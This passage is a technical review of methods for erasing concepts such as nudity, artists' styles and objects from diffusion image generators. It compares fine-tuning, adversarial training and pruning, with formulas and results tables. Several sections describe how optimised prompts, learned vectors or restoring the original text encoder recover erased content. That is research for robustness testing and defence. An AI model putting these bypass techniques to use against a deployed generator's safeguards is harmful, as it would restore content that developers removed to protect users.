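To test style removal, Gandikota and colleagues showed 13 people five real works by an artist and asked how confident they were, from 1 to 5, that another image was by the same artist. Imitations from the unedited model averaged 3.21, and those from ESD-x averaged 1.12. Using guidance to subtract the artist's name during generation, without changing the weights, gave 2.22. The scale is rough, since real works by the same artist averaged only 3.85.

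ESD-u cut the number of I2P images with exposed body parts from 796 to 134. On ten object classes, it lowered classifier accuracy on the erased class from 78.2% to 12.6% on average, but accuracy on the other nine also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. The results varied widely by class. After the edit for "church", the model mostly stopped drawing crosses, but the classifier still found a church in 54.2% of pictures. After the edit for "French horn", it found a French horn in only 0.4%, but accuracy on the other classes fell by 26 points.

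Later papers often write just "ESD" for either variant, and their settings vary. *CoreUnlearn* (Zhao, Zhang and Yin, 2026) trained only attention layers for every method it compared, even for erasing objects, for which Gandikota and colleagues had used ESD-u. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) uses ESD-x with a fifth of the original number of steps and ten times the learning rate. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* found that ESD was the worst of the compared methods at erasing objects, and that the model still drew churches after ESD. The church result agrees with the original one, but a low score for "ESD" on objects in general may be due to the variant or the settings.

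### Aiming for an anchor

Reversing the prompt does not specify what the model should draw instead. *All but One* (2023) states that ESD tends to replace the target with completely unrelated content. It describes an alternative, Safe self-Distillation Diffusion (SDD), which trains the prediction for the target towards the prediction for the empty prompt. This is ESD's formula with η = 0.

*Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces Concept Ablation, which lets the developer choose the replacement for an erased concept. For example, it trains the model to move its prediction for "Grumpy Cat" towards its prediction for "cat". The table extends the earlier example, assuming a prediction of 0.5 for the anchor prompt, which is the prompt for the replacement.

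| Training target | Prediction for the target prompt | Guided prediction at scale 7.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | 0.8 | 4.7 |
| Anchor prompt (Concept Ablation) | 0.5 | 2.45 |
| Empty prompt (SDD) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| ESD with η = 1 | −0.4 | −4.3 |
| ESD with η = 3 | −1.6 | −13.3 |

Kumari and colleagues derive their loss from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. They minimise the divergence between the original model's images for the anchor and the edited model's images for the target. They collect 200 prompts about cats, generate 1,000 pictures from them, and add noise. For each noisy picture, they train the model so that its prediction under the prompt with "Grumpy Cat" matches its own prediction under the prompt with "cat". An extra loss term keeps ordinary cats intact, which matters because "Grumpy Cat"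 contains the word "cat". The edit takes about five minutes.

Ordinary training on mismatched pairs, with the caption "photo of Grumpy Cat" attached to pictures of random cats, took longer to work and erased Nemo and R2D2 less well. Training only the text embedding of the target's name seemed to work just as well when the name was spelled correctly, but the prompt "Van Gough" still produced a Van Gogh. Training the key and value matrices made the erasure robust to small misspellings.

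This method trains only on pictures of the anchor, so the model can still produce some pictures of the target. After Kumari and colleagues erased Van Gogh, the prompt "starry night painting" still produced his painting. They then trained on pictures of the target instead, which removed famous paintings as well but worked slightly less well on specific characters. The evidence is a handful of examples, but it is consistent with how the loss works, since only the second version trains the network on latents that contain Van Gogh's style.

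### Lowering the likelihood of the concept

A more direct approach, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training backwards and raises the error of the noise prediction on pictures of the target.

Gradient ascent trains the model to make large errors, which doesn't specify what it should predict instead. If the true noise is 0.8, then −5 and +7 are both bad predictions, and neither corresponds to a sensible picture. Kumari and colleagues used gradient ascent as a baseline, with a cap on the error and a penalty on how far the weights could move, but the outputs still gradually turned into noise as training continued. Related concepts were also damaged. For example, erasing R2D2 damaged BB8, another robot from the same films. The widespread damage that Lu and colleagues measured in their gradient-ascent model is consistent with this. ESD avoids the problem because its target is always a specific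 combination of two valid predictions.

Task vectors approach the same goal through arithmetic on weights. A developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on pictures of the target, so that it draws them more readily, and subtracts the original weights from the new ones. The result is the task vector τ. The edited model has the weights

θ_new = θ_old − κτ

where κ sets the strength. If the copy had taken just one training step, τ would be a small multiple of the negative gradient, and subtracting it would be exactly one step of gradient ascent. Over many steps the two methods diverge. Gradient ascent recomputes its direction as the model gets worse at the concept, while a task vector comes from a model that was getting better at it and so never passes through broken predictions. The subtraction can still break something, because nothing guarantees that the opposite of a useful change is harmless.

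### Training fewer weights, or protecting the rest

Other methods keep a simple forgetting loss and try to limit the damage. *SalUn* (2023) does this with "gradient-based weight saliency". It computes the gradient of the forgetting loss at the original weights, then updates only the weights with the largest gradients and freezes the rest. However, a gradient predicts the effect of a small change from the starting point, so a weight that begins to matter only after others have changed will stay frozen.

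EraseDiff treats forgetting and preserving as a nested optimization problem. Among the weights that satisfy the forgetting objective, it looks for those with the lowest error on the data to be kept. If the two losses were added in a weighted sum, a large enough improvement in one could offset a worse result on the other. The nested formulation prevents this in principle, but practical algorithms only approximate it.

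Shirkavand, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Fine-Tuning and Concept Suppression for Pruned Diffusion Models*, nest the levels in the opposite order. They work with pruned models, which have been made smaller to save computation and must then be retrained. Leaving a style out of the retraining data does not remove it, particularly when the original model serves as teacher. Among the weights that achieve low retraining error, their method looks for those that minimise the distance between the model's predictions for the target and the anchor. To make this computationally practical, they replace the requirement of low retraining error with a penalty for any error above the lowest achievable, which they estimate by training a second set of weights alongside the first.

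MACE combines fine-tuning with the closed-form edits of projection methods. It first makes a closed-form change to the key and value matrices so that the other words in a prompt no longer carry information about the target. It then trains a LoRA adapter for each concept. LoRA keeps a weight matrix W fixed and learns an addition BA, where B and A are thin matrices. A key matrix that turns 768 numbers into 320 has 245,760 entries, while an addition of rank 4 needs 4,352. Finally, MACE merges the adapters by solving a least-squares problem like UCE's to find one matrix that best reproduces each adapter's output for its own target. Because each adapter trains separately, the concepts cannot interfere with one another until the merge.

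*TRCE* (2025) also begins with a closed-form edit but then trains the self-attention layers and the query matrices, which process the picture. It therefore changes both the effect of the words and some of the layers that ESD-x leaves unchanged.

### What the objectives have in common

Most of these methods try to move the model away from one set of images while keeping it close to its original behaviour. Khalafi, Ribeiro and Ding (2026), in *Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, write this as a constrained optimisation problem. Let q be the original model's distribution over images, u the distribution for the unwanted concept, and p the edited model's distribution. One version of the problem is to

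minimise D(p ‖ q) subject to D(p ‖ u) ≥ b

where D is the KL divergence and b is the required separation. KL divergence is not symmetric: D(p ‖ q) averages over images from the edited model, D(q ‖ p) over images from the original. The order of the arguments turns out to decide what kind of edit is best.

With the order shown, the solution is a power of q divided by a power of u. ESD's target has this form, since its starting formula equals q^(1+η) / u^η up to a constant. With the arguments swapped, the solution is a difference, q − αu, which corresponds to gradient ascent on the unwanted data combined with ordinary training on the rest. Khalafi and colleagues add a third version, which limits the average likelihood under u of the images the edited model produces. Its solution is q · exp(−λu).

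An invented example with three kinds of picture shows how much the choice matters. The strengths are set to η = 1, α = 0.24 and λ = 4.6 so that each edit leaves churches in about 1% of pictures.

| Distribution | Churches | Castles | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, q | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Unwanted concept, u | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Ratio (ESD) | 1% | 11% | 88% |
| Difference (ascent with retention) | 1% | 35% | 64% |
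| Likelihood limit | 1% | 27% | 72% |

The ratio removes churches and most of the castles. Cars are ten times rarer under "church" than in general, so dividing by u strongly favours them, and they replace everything that even slightly resembles a church. This may partly explain why ESD's replacements can look unrelated to the target. The other two edits change the balance between castles and cars much less.

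Khalafi and colleagues found the same pattern when they removed one of three clusters from a simple artificial distribution. They also removed horses from pictures of cowboys in Stable Diffusion 1.4. For the same degree of removal, the likelihood limit kept the cowboys closer to the original than an ESD-style target did. This test is narrow, and a real network may not reach the ideal distribution. Khalafi and colleagues expect the gap to grow when the erased and retained concepts overlap heavily or when training uses low-rank adapters.

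The constraints help most when there are several concepts to remove. Khalafi and colleagues prove that weighting the separate losses suitably gives the same solution as the constraints. Their algorithm finds those weights by alternating between training the model and raising the weight of any concept that is still too close. Concepts that are harder to remove end up with larger weights, which a developer would otherwise have to tune by hand.

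Concept Ablation fits the scheme less well because it trains the model towards a chosen anchor, while none of the three versions specifies where the probability should go. The framework also describes only the model's output images, so a better trade-off within it is not evidence that a concept is harder to restore.

### Which denoising steps to train

Early denoising steps settle the layout of a picture, and later ones add detail. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process*, argue that developers should skip the early steps when fine-tuning, because the details that identify a concept have not appeared yet and training can only damage the layout. When they trained ESD on only the last 70% of steps, it erased concepts nearly as well as when they used all of them (85.9% against 88.2%), with about the same image quality and a fifth less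 training time. Using only the first 70% severely worsened image quality, raising the Fréchet Inception Distance from 15.4 to 69.7.

They treat this as confirmation of their theory, but training on all steps, including the early ones, did no harm. Training on early steps therefore cannot be damaging by itself. Perhaps training on the late steps corrects some of the damage, or the early-only run was unstable. *TRCE* fine-tunes on the first half of the steps and uses 2,000 samples from the empty prompt to keep the rest of the model from changing. The better choice of steps probably depends on the other terms in the loss.

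### Smaller edits and newer models

*CoreUnlearn* takes the idea of a minimal edit furthest. Zhao and colleagues start from the difference the concept makes to the prediction, the 0.6 in the earlier example, and train a small network to split it into four parts. They label the parts by changing the starting noise or perturbing the text embedding and seeing what varies. They assume that the part that changes with the text but not with the noise carries the concept's identity. Fine-tuning then pushes that part away from its original value and keeps the other three fixed. It stops once the part has moved by about 3% of the length of the whole difference.

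A further term holds the prediction for the empty prompt at its original value. ESD's loss omits this, although the trained layers process the empty prompt as well. If the 0.2 in the example drifted down to −0.4, it would equal the prediction for "church", and guidance would have nothing left to amplify. Zhao and colleagues added the term to the older methods too, with these results on ten object classes:

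| Method, with the empty-prompt term | Accuracy on erased object (%) | Accuracy on other objects (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 90.5 | 90.5 |
| UCE | 1.9 | 76.8 |
| Concept Ablation | 7.2 | 82.9 |
| SDD | 9.4 | 82.1 |
| ESD | 15.2 | 83.8 |
| CoreUnlearn | 9.4 | 87.8 |

CoreUnlearn's advantage is how well it preserves other concepts. Much of the progress since 2023 seems to come from the empty-prompt term, which by itself raised Concept Ablation from 75.7% to 82.9% on the other objects and also improved its erasure. ESD was an exception, since the term weakened its erasure from 9.2% to 15.2%. Zhao and colleagues aim for a "shallower" erasure, the smallest change that makes a classifier give a different label. This is a sensible way to protect the rest of the model, but it deliberately leaves most of the concept's contribution in place, which could make the edit easier to undo.

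On transformer generators, fine-tuning has to work with velocities instead of noise, and the formula for ESD's target carries over to them. A velocity is a fixed multiple of the noisy latent plus a fixed multiple of the gradient of the log-probability. The coefficients in ESD's target, 1 + η and −η, add up to 1, so the latent's term is unchanged and the gradients combine as they do with noise. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) calls ESD "fundamentally incompatible" with Stable Diffusion 3 because of how that model schedules its denoising steps, but the formula for ESD's target does not involve the schedule.

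EraseAnything, built for Flux, uses this kind of loss. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a two-level baseline of the same design. The lower level trains on an ESD loss for velocities and a penalty for attention to the target concept's tokens, while the upper level preserves unrelated concepts. *FlowErase-OPD* itself uses on-policy distillation, in which a model generates samples and learns from a teacher's predictions on them. ESD had already used its own model's samples in 2023. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) replaces the fixed prediction target with a reward, so the developer scores finished images instead of specifying a prediction for every step.

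The distinction between ESD-x and ESD-u is harder to carry over than the loss. In Flux's dual-stream blocks, a developer can still train the text matrices alone, but in Z-Image, any edit to the shared matrices acts like ESD-x and ESD-u applied together. The text-only correction in *Z-Erase* restores something close to ESD-x, which again limits the edit to the part of the network that processes the prompt.

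## What does adversarial training add?

Fine-tuning methods mostly train on prompts that name the target, so developers don't know how the edited model will respond to prompts they didn't think of. Adversarial training finds such prompts automatically and trains the model against them. The idea comes from image classification, where developers train a classifier on pictures that a program has altered to fool it.

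### A search inside the training loop

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, write this as two nested problems. Let c be the target's prompt, ε_θ the model being edited and ε\* the frozen original. The inner problem is to find, among inputs close to c, the input v that minimises

‖ε_θ(z_t, v) − ε\*(z_t, c)‖²

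A small value means that the edited model now responds to v as the original responded to c. The outer problem is to adjust the weights so that an erasure loss is small for that input:

minimise L_erase(θ, v) over θ

In the earlier example, the original model predicts 0.8 for "church", and ESD trains the edited model to predict −0.4. The inner loss for "church" is then (−0.4 − 0.8)² = 1.44. If some odd phrase still makes the edited model predict 0.75, its inner loss is only 0.0025, so the search picks that phrase. The outer step trains the model to predict something near −0.4 for that phrase too, so the next search has to find a different input.

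In ordinary adversarial training, the search for adversarial inputs raises the same loss that training lowers. In concept unlearning, the search and the training can use different losses, so a developer can add the search to almost any erasure method.

### AdvUnlearn and the cost of robustness

Zhang and colleagues call their method AdvUnlearn. Its outer problem uses ESD's loss plus a term that preserves other content:

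L_ESD(θ, v) + γ E ‖ε_θ(z_t, r) − ε\*(z_t, r)‖²

Here r is a prompt from a list of 243, such as "a photo of" followed by an everyday object, and γ sets the weight given to preservation. The search optimises a vector placed before the concept's name. Because the name stays in the prompt, the original model should still recognise the concept, and ESD's target should still point away from it.

They measure robustness with UnlearnDiffAtk, an automated prompt search that several of them had published earlier. It starts from prompts that make the unedited model produce nudity. The success rate is the share of those prompts for which an optimised version still makes the edited model produce nudity. The table gives their results for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Lower numbers are better in both columns.

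| Method | Part edited | Successful optimised prompts (%) | Fréchet Inception Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | None | 100 | 16.7 |
| ESD | Denoiser | 73.2 | 18.2 |
| ESD with search | Denoiser | 43.5 | 26.5 |
| AdvUnlearn (search and preservation) | Denoiser | 64.8 | 19.9 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.5 | 59.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.1 | 19.3 |

On the denoiser, adding the search to ESD cut the attack success rate by 30 points but badly damaged image quality. Adding the preservation term restored most of the lost quality but sacrificed most of the gain in robustness. Editing the text encoder instead gave a much better compromise between robustness and image quality, though the CLIP score on ordinary captions still fell from 0.311 to 0.290.

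Zhang and colleagues had a language model remove any preservation prompt likely to lead to nudity. Without that filter, the success rate was 38.0% instead of 21.1%, presumably because some prompts preserved what the edit was supposed to remove. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.7 improved the CLIP score from 0.282 to 0.300 but also increased the success rate from 13.2% to 36.6%.

AdvUnlearn did better on styles and objects. After it edited the text encoder, optimised prompts recovered Van Gogh's style 2% of the time and churches 6% of the time, compared with 36% and 60% for ESD. Image quality stayed close to the original in both cases. Editing only the first layer of the encoder was enough for these concepts, whereas nudity required editing many layers.

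The search makes training slow. Each iteration took 79 seconds with 30 search steps, so the full 1,000 iterations would take about 22 hours on one graphics card. Using a single search step cut the time per iteration to 12 seconds and raised the success rate to 28.9%.

### Why edit the text encoder?

Zhang and colleagues chose to train the text encoder partly because it has fewer weights than the denoiser, so training converges faster, and because one edited encoder can serve several models. They also cite earlier work which found that the encoder controls much of a picture's content. Another possible reason is that an edited denoiser must handle every embedding the intact encoder can produce, while editing the encoder can prevent some of those embeddings from being produced.

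The table does not show how much of the improvement comes from adversarial training, since plain ESD on the text encoder already resisted almost every optimised prompt, though it ruined the images. Isolating the effect would require a comparison with an encoder edit that uses the preservation term but no search. The gain from increasing the search from 1 to 30 steps suggests that the search contributes something.

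An edited encoder also works in other models with compatible denoisers. Moving it into Stable Diffusion 1.5 lowered the success rate from 95.7% to 16.2%. In two community models, the rate fell less, from 90.1% to 61.3% in DreamShaper and from 83.1% to 43.0% in Protogen.

Because encoders are easy to swap, Bui's objection to encoder-only edits also applies to AdvUnlearn: restoring the original encoder undoes the edit completely. Making the edit before the first release wouldn't help much, because Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses a CLIP encoder that was already public. AdvUnlearn's 21.1% therefore applies when a company runs the model itself or users leave the edited encoder in place. The denoiser version's 64.8% is a better guide to this approach when someone is willing to replace the encoder.

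### Repeating a closed-form edit

RECE shows that adversarial training doesn't require gradual training of the weights. Gong, Chen and colleagues, in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, first apply UCE and then look for the embedding v that minimises

Σ ‖W_new v − W_old c‖² + λ‖v‖²

where the sum runs over all the key and value matrices. This is the inner problem again, with keys and values in place of noise predictions. The expression is quadratic in v, so it has a closed-form solution. RECE then treats v as a new target, applies UCE's formula to it, and repeats.

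The two-dimensional example from UCE shows why the second term is needed. The edited matrix was [0.09, 0; 0.91, 1], and the target was (1, 0). With λ = 0, the search returns (11, −10), which the edited matrix maps to (1, 0), the target's old output. This vector is about 15 times as long as the target and lies largely along the axis of (0, 1), the embedding the edit was meant to preserve, so erasing it would risk damaging that embedding. Gong and colleagues saw similar damage when they left out the penalty: the model drew unrelated concepts poorly.

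The example has an exact answer because its edited matrix is invertible. In a full-size model, if the factor that UCE applies to every key and value matrix is invertible, a single embedding reproduces all the old keys and values. Another round of RECE changes the factor but usually leaves it invertible, so an embedding that restores the concept still exists, although it is a different one and perhaps further from anything a real prompt would produce.

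The results are consistent with this limit. On the I2P prompts, RECE's images showed 66 exposed body parts, compared with 186 for UCE. The success rate of Ring-A-Bell, which constructs prompts without access to the edited model, fell from 33.1% to 13.4%. The success rate of UnlearnDiffAtk, which optimises prompts on the edited model, fell only from 79.6% to 65.5%. Together, these reductions are good evidence that the adversarial step helps, even though most UnlearnDiffAtk prompts still worked.

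More rounds of adversarial training do not necessarily help. When Gong and colleagues erased nudity, the embeddings from the first three searches still produced it in the edited model, but later ones did not. Erasing the later embeddings would only have damaged other content, so the team kept an earlier version of the model.

The search can also miss parts of a concept that its starting word covers poorly. In 60 pictures that the unedited model made from the prompt "nudity", a detector found 89 exposed female body parts and one male part. RECE reduced the number of exposed female parts in the I2P pictures from 204 to 8, but the number of male parts only from 56 to 10.

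Other methods organise the two steps differently. RACE perturbs the target's text embedding while it fine-tunes the model, and Receler trains small adapters inside the denoiser. STEREO first collects inputs that make the model generate the concept again, then uses them in a single robust erasure.

### Searching for the training target too

AdvUnlearn searches for inputs, but its loss still depends on a word the developer chose. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *AEGIS* that this word is the weak point. After they used ESD to erase "nudity", the model's predictions for "nudity" and "naked" moved well away from the original ones, but its predictions for "sexual", "erotic" and "impure" changed much less.

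AEGIS therefore adds a second search, for an embedding a that minimises

‖ε\*(z_t, a) − ε_θ(z_t, c)‖² + ‖ε\*(z_t, a) − ε\*(z_t, c)‖²

The embedding *a* then replaces the concept's name in ESD's training target, so the model learns to move away from *a* instead of from one word. Li and colleagues describe *a* as close to the centre of a group of related words. The formula doesn't refer to the other words, so this explanation is a hypothesis, but changing the target made a large difference. All the edits in this table change the denoiser.

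| Edit for nudity | Success rate under UnlearnDiffAtk (%) |
|---|---|
| ESD | 76.1 |
| Search for inputs only (AdvUnlearn) | 64.8 |
| Search for a target only | 26.1 |
| Both searches | 5.6 |

Searching for a training target helped more than searching for adversarial inputs, and doing both worked best. When a prompt still gets an edited model to generate the removed concept, the cause may therefore be a poorly chosen target as much as a lack of adversarial examples.

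AEGIS also does without preservation prompts. Instead, it penalises the squared distance between the new weights and the old ones, much as UCE does. Li and colleagues argue that a short list of prompts cannot represent everything the model knows and may teach it some of the erased concept again. The penalty can obstruct the erasure, however, so they apply it selectively. Let g be the gradient of the erasure loss, and let u be the unit vector pointing from the original weights to the current ones. When the next update would carry the weights further along u, AEGIS replaces g with

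g − ω (g · u) u

With ω = 1, this is an orthogonal projector that removes the part of the update along u. AEGIS starts with ω = 0 so that the first updates can be devoted mainly to erasure, and adjusts ω during training.

The full method had an attack success rate of 8.5% for nudity and a Fréchet Inception Distance of 17.4. When Li and colleagues replaced the weight penalty with preservation prompts, these rose to 9.9% and 18.2. Leaving out the prompts therefore worsened neither result in this test, though it explains little of the robustness.

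AEGIS edits the denoiser, so restoring the original text encoder does not undo it. Its 8.5% is therefore more relevant to models with public weights than AdvUnlearn's 21.1%. AEGIS was less effective on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where 26.8% of the optimised prompts succeeded. That model has a different text encoder and training data, and Li and colleagues suggest that its concepts are more entangled.

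### The EraseFlow comparison

Kusumba, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *EraseFlow*, compared several adversarial methods with a new method that uses no adversarial search. EraseFlow generates a picture from an anchor prompt, such as "fully dressed", and records the whole denoising path from noise to image. It then trains the model to follow that path when the prompt is the target. The loss for a path x_T, …, x_0 is

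(log Z + Σ log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) − log β − Σ log q(x_t | x_{t−1}))²

The first sum measures how likely the edited model is to follow the path under the target prompt c, and the second measures how likely the noising process is to follow it in reverse. Z is a number learned during training, and β is a constant. Kusumba and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, if the loss is zero, the edited model's images for the target prompt follow the same distribution as the original model's images for the anchor. The proof covers only that prompt, so robustness to other prompts has to be tested.

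They erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. In the table, "optimised" means prompts from UnlearnDiffAtk, and "ordinary" means I2P prompts without optimisation.

| Method | Optimised prompts (%) | Ordinary prompts (%) | Fréchet Inception Distance | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 100 | 93.7 | 18.9 | — |
| UCE | 87.3 | 19.7 | 18.4 | 0.1 |
| ESD | 78.8 | 13.3 | 18.8 | 45 |
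| RACE | 50.8 | 2.8 | 21.4 | 225 |
| EraseFlow | 33.9 | 2.8 | 17.9 | 2.8 |
| AdvUnlearn | 16.9 | 1.4 | 21.6 | 1,440 |
| EraseFlow with AdvUnlearn | 1.4 | 1.4 | 22.2 | 1,455 |

In the two percentage columns, a prompt counts as a success if a nudity detector flags the resulting picture at a threshold of 0.6. Kusumba and colleagues say both test sets contain 142 prompts, but most of the figures for optimised prompts match whole-number counts out of 118 (AdvUnlearn's 16.9% matches 20 out of 118). The lowest figure matches 2 out of 141, so the rows may not all use the same prompts. Even if they do, two successes are too few for a precise estimate, and the true success rate for similar prompts could plausibly be as high as 5%.

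RACE, EraseFlow and AdvUnlearn give similar results on ordinary prompts but very different results on optimised ones. EraseFlow resisted optimised prompts better than RACE did, with better image quality and about one-eightieth of the training time, so adversarial training is not the only way to make an edit more robust. Its advantage also depends on the concept. On an automatic measure of similarity to the styles of Van Gogh and Caravaggio (lower is better), AdvUnlearn scored 47.3, compared with 65.4 for EraseFlow, 67.9 for RACE and 68.5 for ESD.

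The combination with the lowest success rate, 1.4%, pairs EraseFlow's denoiser with AdvUnlearn's text encoder and then trains the encoder a little further. Someone who restored the original encoder would be left with EraseFlow alone, whose success rate was 33.9%. The 1.4% therefore does not measure how well the combination would hold up after a public release.

These results may also not carry over to newer generators. Kusumba and colleagues found that EraseFlow lowered the success rate of Ring-A-Bell prompts on Flux only from 72.2% to 53.2%, whereas none of those prompts succeeded on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with EraseFlow.

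### When the test resembles the training

Kusumba and colleagues caution that AdvUnlearn trains on the kind of input that UnlearnDiffAtk uses to test it. Zhang and colleagues call the test "unseen" because its search minimises a different loss from the one used in training. But both training and test put an optimised prefix in front of a prompt, so a model trained to resist one kind of prefix could do well against the other without resisting different inputs.

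Zhang and colleagues also tested AdvUnlearn with P4D, a prompt search that does use the training loss. P4D succeeded 19.7% of the time, compared with 21.1% for UnlearnDiffAtk. The two attacks also had similar success rates against the other methods in that comparison, so resisting both is only slightly stronger evidence of robustness than resisting one.

However, the two tests sometimes give different results. In Li and colleagues' results for nudity, STEREO let through 14.1% of prompts from UnlearnDiffAtk and 45.8% from P4D. The denoiser version of AdvUnlearn let through 64.8% and 80.1%, so it did worse on P4D, the test that shares its training loss. The highest rate for each method is more informative than the average, because someone trying to recover a concept can choose the search that works best.

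Textual inversion, which learns a vector from pictures of the target, is a more demanding test. Zhang and colleagues tried it on the text-encoder version of AdvUnlearn, with these success rates:

| Erased concept | Optimised text (%) | Learned vector (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 21.1 | 39.4 |
| Van Gogh's style | 2 | 28 |
| Church | 6 | 36 |
| Parachute | 14 | 48 |
| Garbage truck | 8 | 44 |

The vector can take values that no real word has, so the search has more freedom. AdvUnlearn also trains against continuous vectors, but only as a prefix to the concept's name. Its robustness evidently carries over only partly to learned vectors. None of these tests includes the unfinished pictures that Lu and colleagues gave to edited models, including STEREO and RECE.

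A low attack success rate can also mean that the model no longer works. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, only 2.1% of optimised nudity prompts succeeded against EraseDiff, but its images were poor (Fréchet Inception Distance of 233) and looked similar whatever the prompt. Even when image quality is good, the success rate is only a lower bound on how often the concept could return, because a longer or better-adapted search might succeed more often.

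## What does pruning change?

Adversarial training protects an edited model against the kinds of input that its search can find. Pruning needs no such search, because it sets weights to zero, and a zero weight contributes nothing whatever the prompt is. Suppose a weight of 0.5 helps to draw the target and normally receives an input of 4, so it contributes 2. If fine-tuning shrinks the weight to 0.05, the contribution falls to 0.2, but a prompt that raises the input to 40 restores it to 2, which could not happen if the weight were zero. This protection covers only the pruned weights, so it depends on choosing the right ones.

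### How ConceptPrune chooses weights

*ConceptPrune* (Chavhan, Li and Hospedales, 2024) scores weights using a measure from Wanda, a method for shrinking language models. Wanda deletes the lowest-scoring weights, which matter least to the output, whereas ConceptPrune deletes high-scoring weights that matter more for the target concept than for other prompts. ConceptPrune involves no training.

ConceptPrune edits the feed-forward layers, which most other methods don't target. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16 feed-forward blocks, each with two weight matrices. One matrix turns the features at a position in the picture into a longer list of hidden values, and the other, W, combines those values into the output. ConceptPrune changes only W, whose entry W_ij connects hidden value j to output i.

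The developer writes pairs of prompts, such as "a cat in the style of Van Gogh" and "a cat", and runs both through the unedited model from the same starting noise. At each denoising step, every weight gets the score

S_ij = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖

where X_j lists the values of hidden unit j over all the prompts and all positions in the picture, and ‖X_j‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. Each weight therefore has a target score and a reference score. ConceptPrune marks a weight if its target score is in the top k% of its row and also exceeds its reference score. It then sets to zero every weight that it marked at any of roughly the first ten of 50 steps.

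Chavhan and colleagues used k = 2% for styles and objects and k = 1% for nudity. The early steps serve only to select the weights. The denoiser uses the same weights at every step, so deleting a weight affects all of them. Ten selections of 2% could cover up to 20% of the matrix, but the final selections covered only 1% to 3%, so the weights selected at each step must be mostly the same.

### An example with two weights

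Take a row with two weights, 0.5 and −0.2, and suppose their inputs have these strengths:

| Weight | Input strength, target | Input strength, reference | Target score | Reference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| −0.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.24 |

ConceptPrune removes the weight 0.5 because it has the highest target score in its row, and that score, 2.0, is higher than its reference score of 0.25. It keeps the weight −0.2 because its target score of 0.2 is lower than its reference score of 0.24. Real rows have at least 1,280 weights, so a k of 2% selects at least about 26 candidates in each.

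Both scores for a weight contain the same factor |W_ij|, which cancels when ConceptPrune compares them. The comparison therefore depends only on whether the hidden unit responds more strongly to the target prompts, here 4 against 0.5. The weight's size affects only its rank in the row.

The comparison also ignores how far apart the two scores are. A weight that scores 2.0 for the target and 1.9 for the reference prompts would be pruned too, although it matters almost as much for ordinary pictures as for the target. Even when the gap is large, pruning the weight removes what it contributed to images from the reference prompts.

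### Results in 2024

In Chavhan and colleagues' tests, pruning reduced the number of I2P prompts that produced nudity from 796 to 47. For artists' styles, the pruned model's picture matched the prompt less well than the unedited model's in 94% of cases, compared with 49% for ESD and 44% for UCE. Pruning also raised the Fréchet Inception Distance from 14.5 to 16.9.

After pruning, a classifier found the erased object in an average of 1.8% of pictures across ten object classes. For churches, the figure was 1.9%, compared with 54.2% after ESD. Scores on the other nine classes averaged 80.4% and reached 98.6% after one edit, although the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored only 78.2% in Gandikota and colleagues' test. Deleting weights is unlikely to make a model better at drawing other objects, so the prompts or settings were probably easier than in that test.

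Optimised prompts from UnlearnDiffAtk recovered nudity 64.8% of the time after pruning, compared with 76.1% after ESD. The gap was wider for Van Gogh's style (2% against 32%) and churches (22% against 60%).

The main side effect of pruning is the loss of related concepts, which the choice of reference prompts may explain. When Chavhan and colleagues erased the English springer, a breed of spaniel, some related breeds disappeared too. Their target prompts for objects put the object in a scene, as in "a parachute in a garden", while the reference prompts named only the scene. This comparison would make a hidden unit that responds to dogs in general look specific to springers. Reference prompts that contained other dogs might have protected it. Styles have the same problem, because a unit that responds to any painting will respond more to "a cat in the style of Van Gogh" than to "a cat". Chavhan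 and colleagues tested for harm to other content mainly with everyday captions, which would seldom reveal damage to other painters' styles.

Pruning has no anchor concept, so the developer can't choose what replaces the target. Sometimes the replacement is easy to predict. When Chavhan and colleagues pruned "male" or "female" weights and asked for pictures of people in 35 professions, the apparent gender switched in about 87% of cases. In some of the remaining cases, the person disappeared from the picture.

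### Pruning guided by an erasure loss

In *Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models*, Yang, Cao and Xu (2024) turned to pruning after asking why optimised prompts can make fine-tuned models generate an erased concept. They suspected that fine-tuning deactivates the hidden units that generate the concept but doesn't remove them, so an unusual prompt can reactivate them.

To test this, they compared the original model with one edited by ESD. Their units are channels, each a map of activation values across the picture, in the denoiser's residual blocks. They measured how much ESD had reduced each channel's activation for the target prompt:

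ρ = E [‖z_old(c)‖₁ − ‖z_ESD(c)‖₁]

where z is the channel's map and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values. They called the five channels with the largest ρ in each layer "concept neurons". They then measured how much each channel in the edited model changed when an adversarial prompt replaced the ordinary one:

δ = E ‖z_ESD(c) − z_ESD(c_adv)‖₁

Concept neurons changed more than other neurons for nudity, Van Gogh's style and churches. In heat maps of individual channels, the activation vanished after ESD and returned with the adversarial prompt.

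Part of this result follows from how Yang and colleagues picked the channels. They chose those that ESD had suppressed most, and a prompt that restores the picture is likely to restore them too. Since δ isn't scaled, channels with large activations also have more room to change. The heat maps are better evidence for their explanation because they show, though only in a few examples, the concept returning through the same channels rather than through different ones.

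Yang and colleagues did not prune these channels in their main method, because a channel may serve other concepts as well. They gave every weight in the chosen layers an on-off switch and trained the switches with an existing erasure loss:

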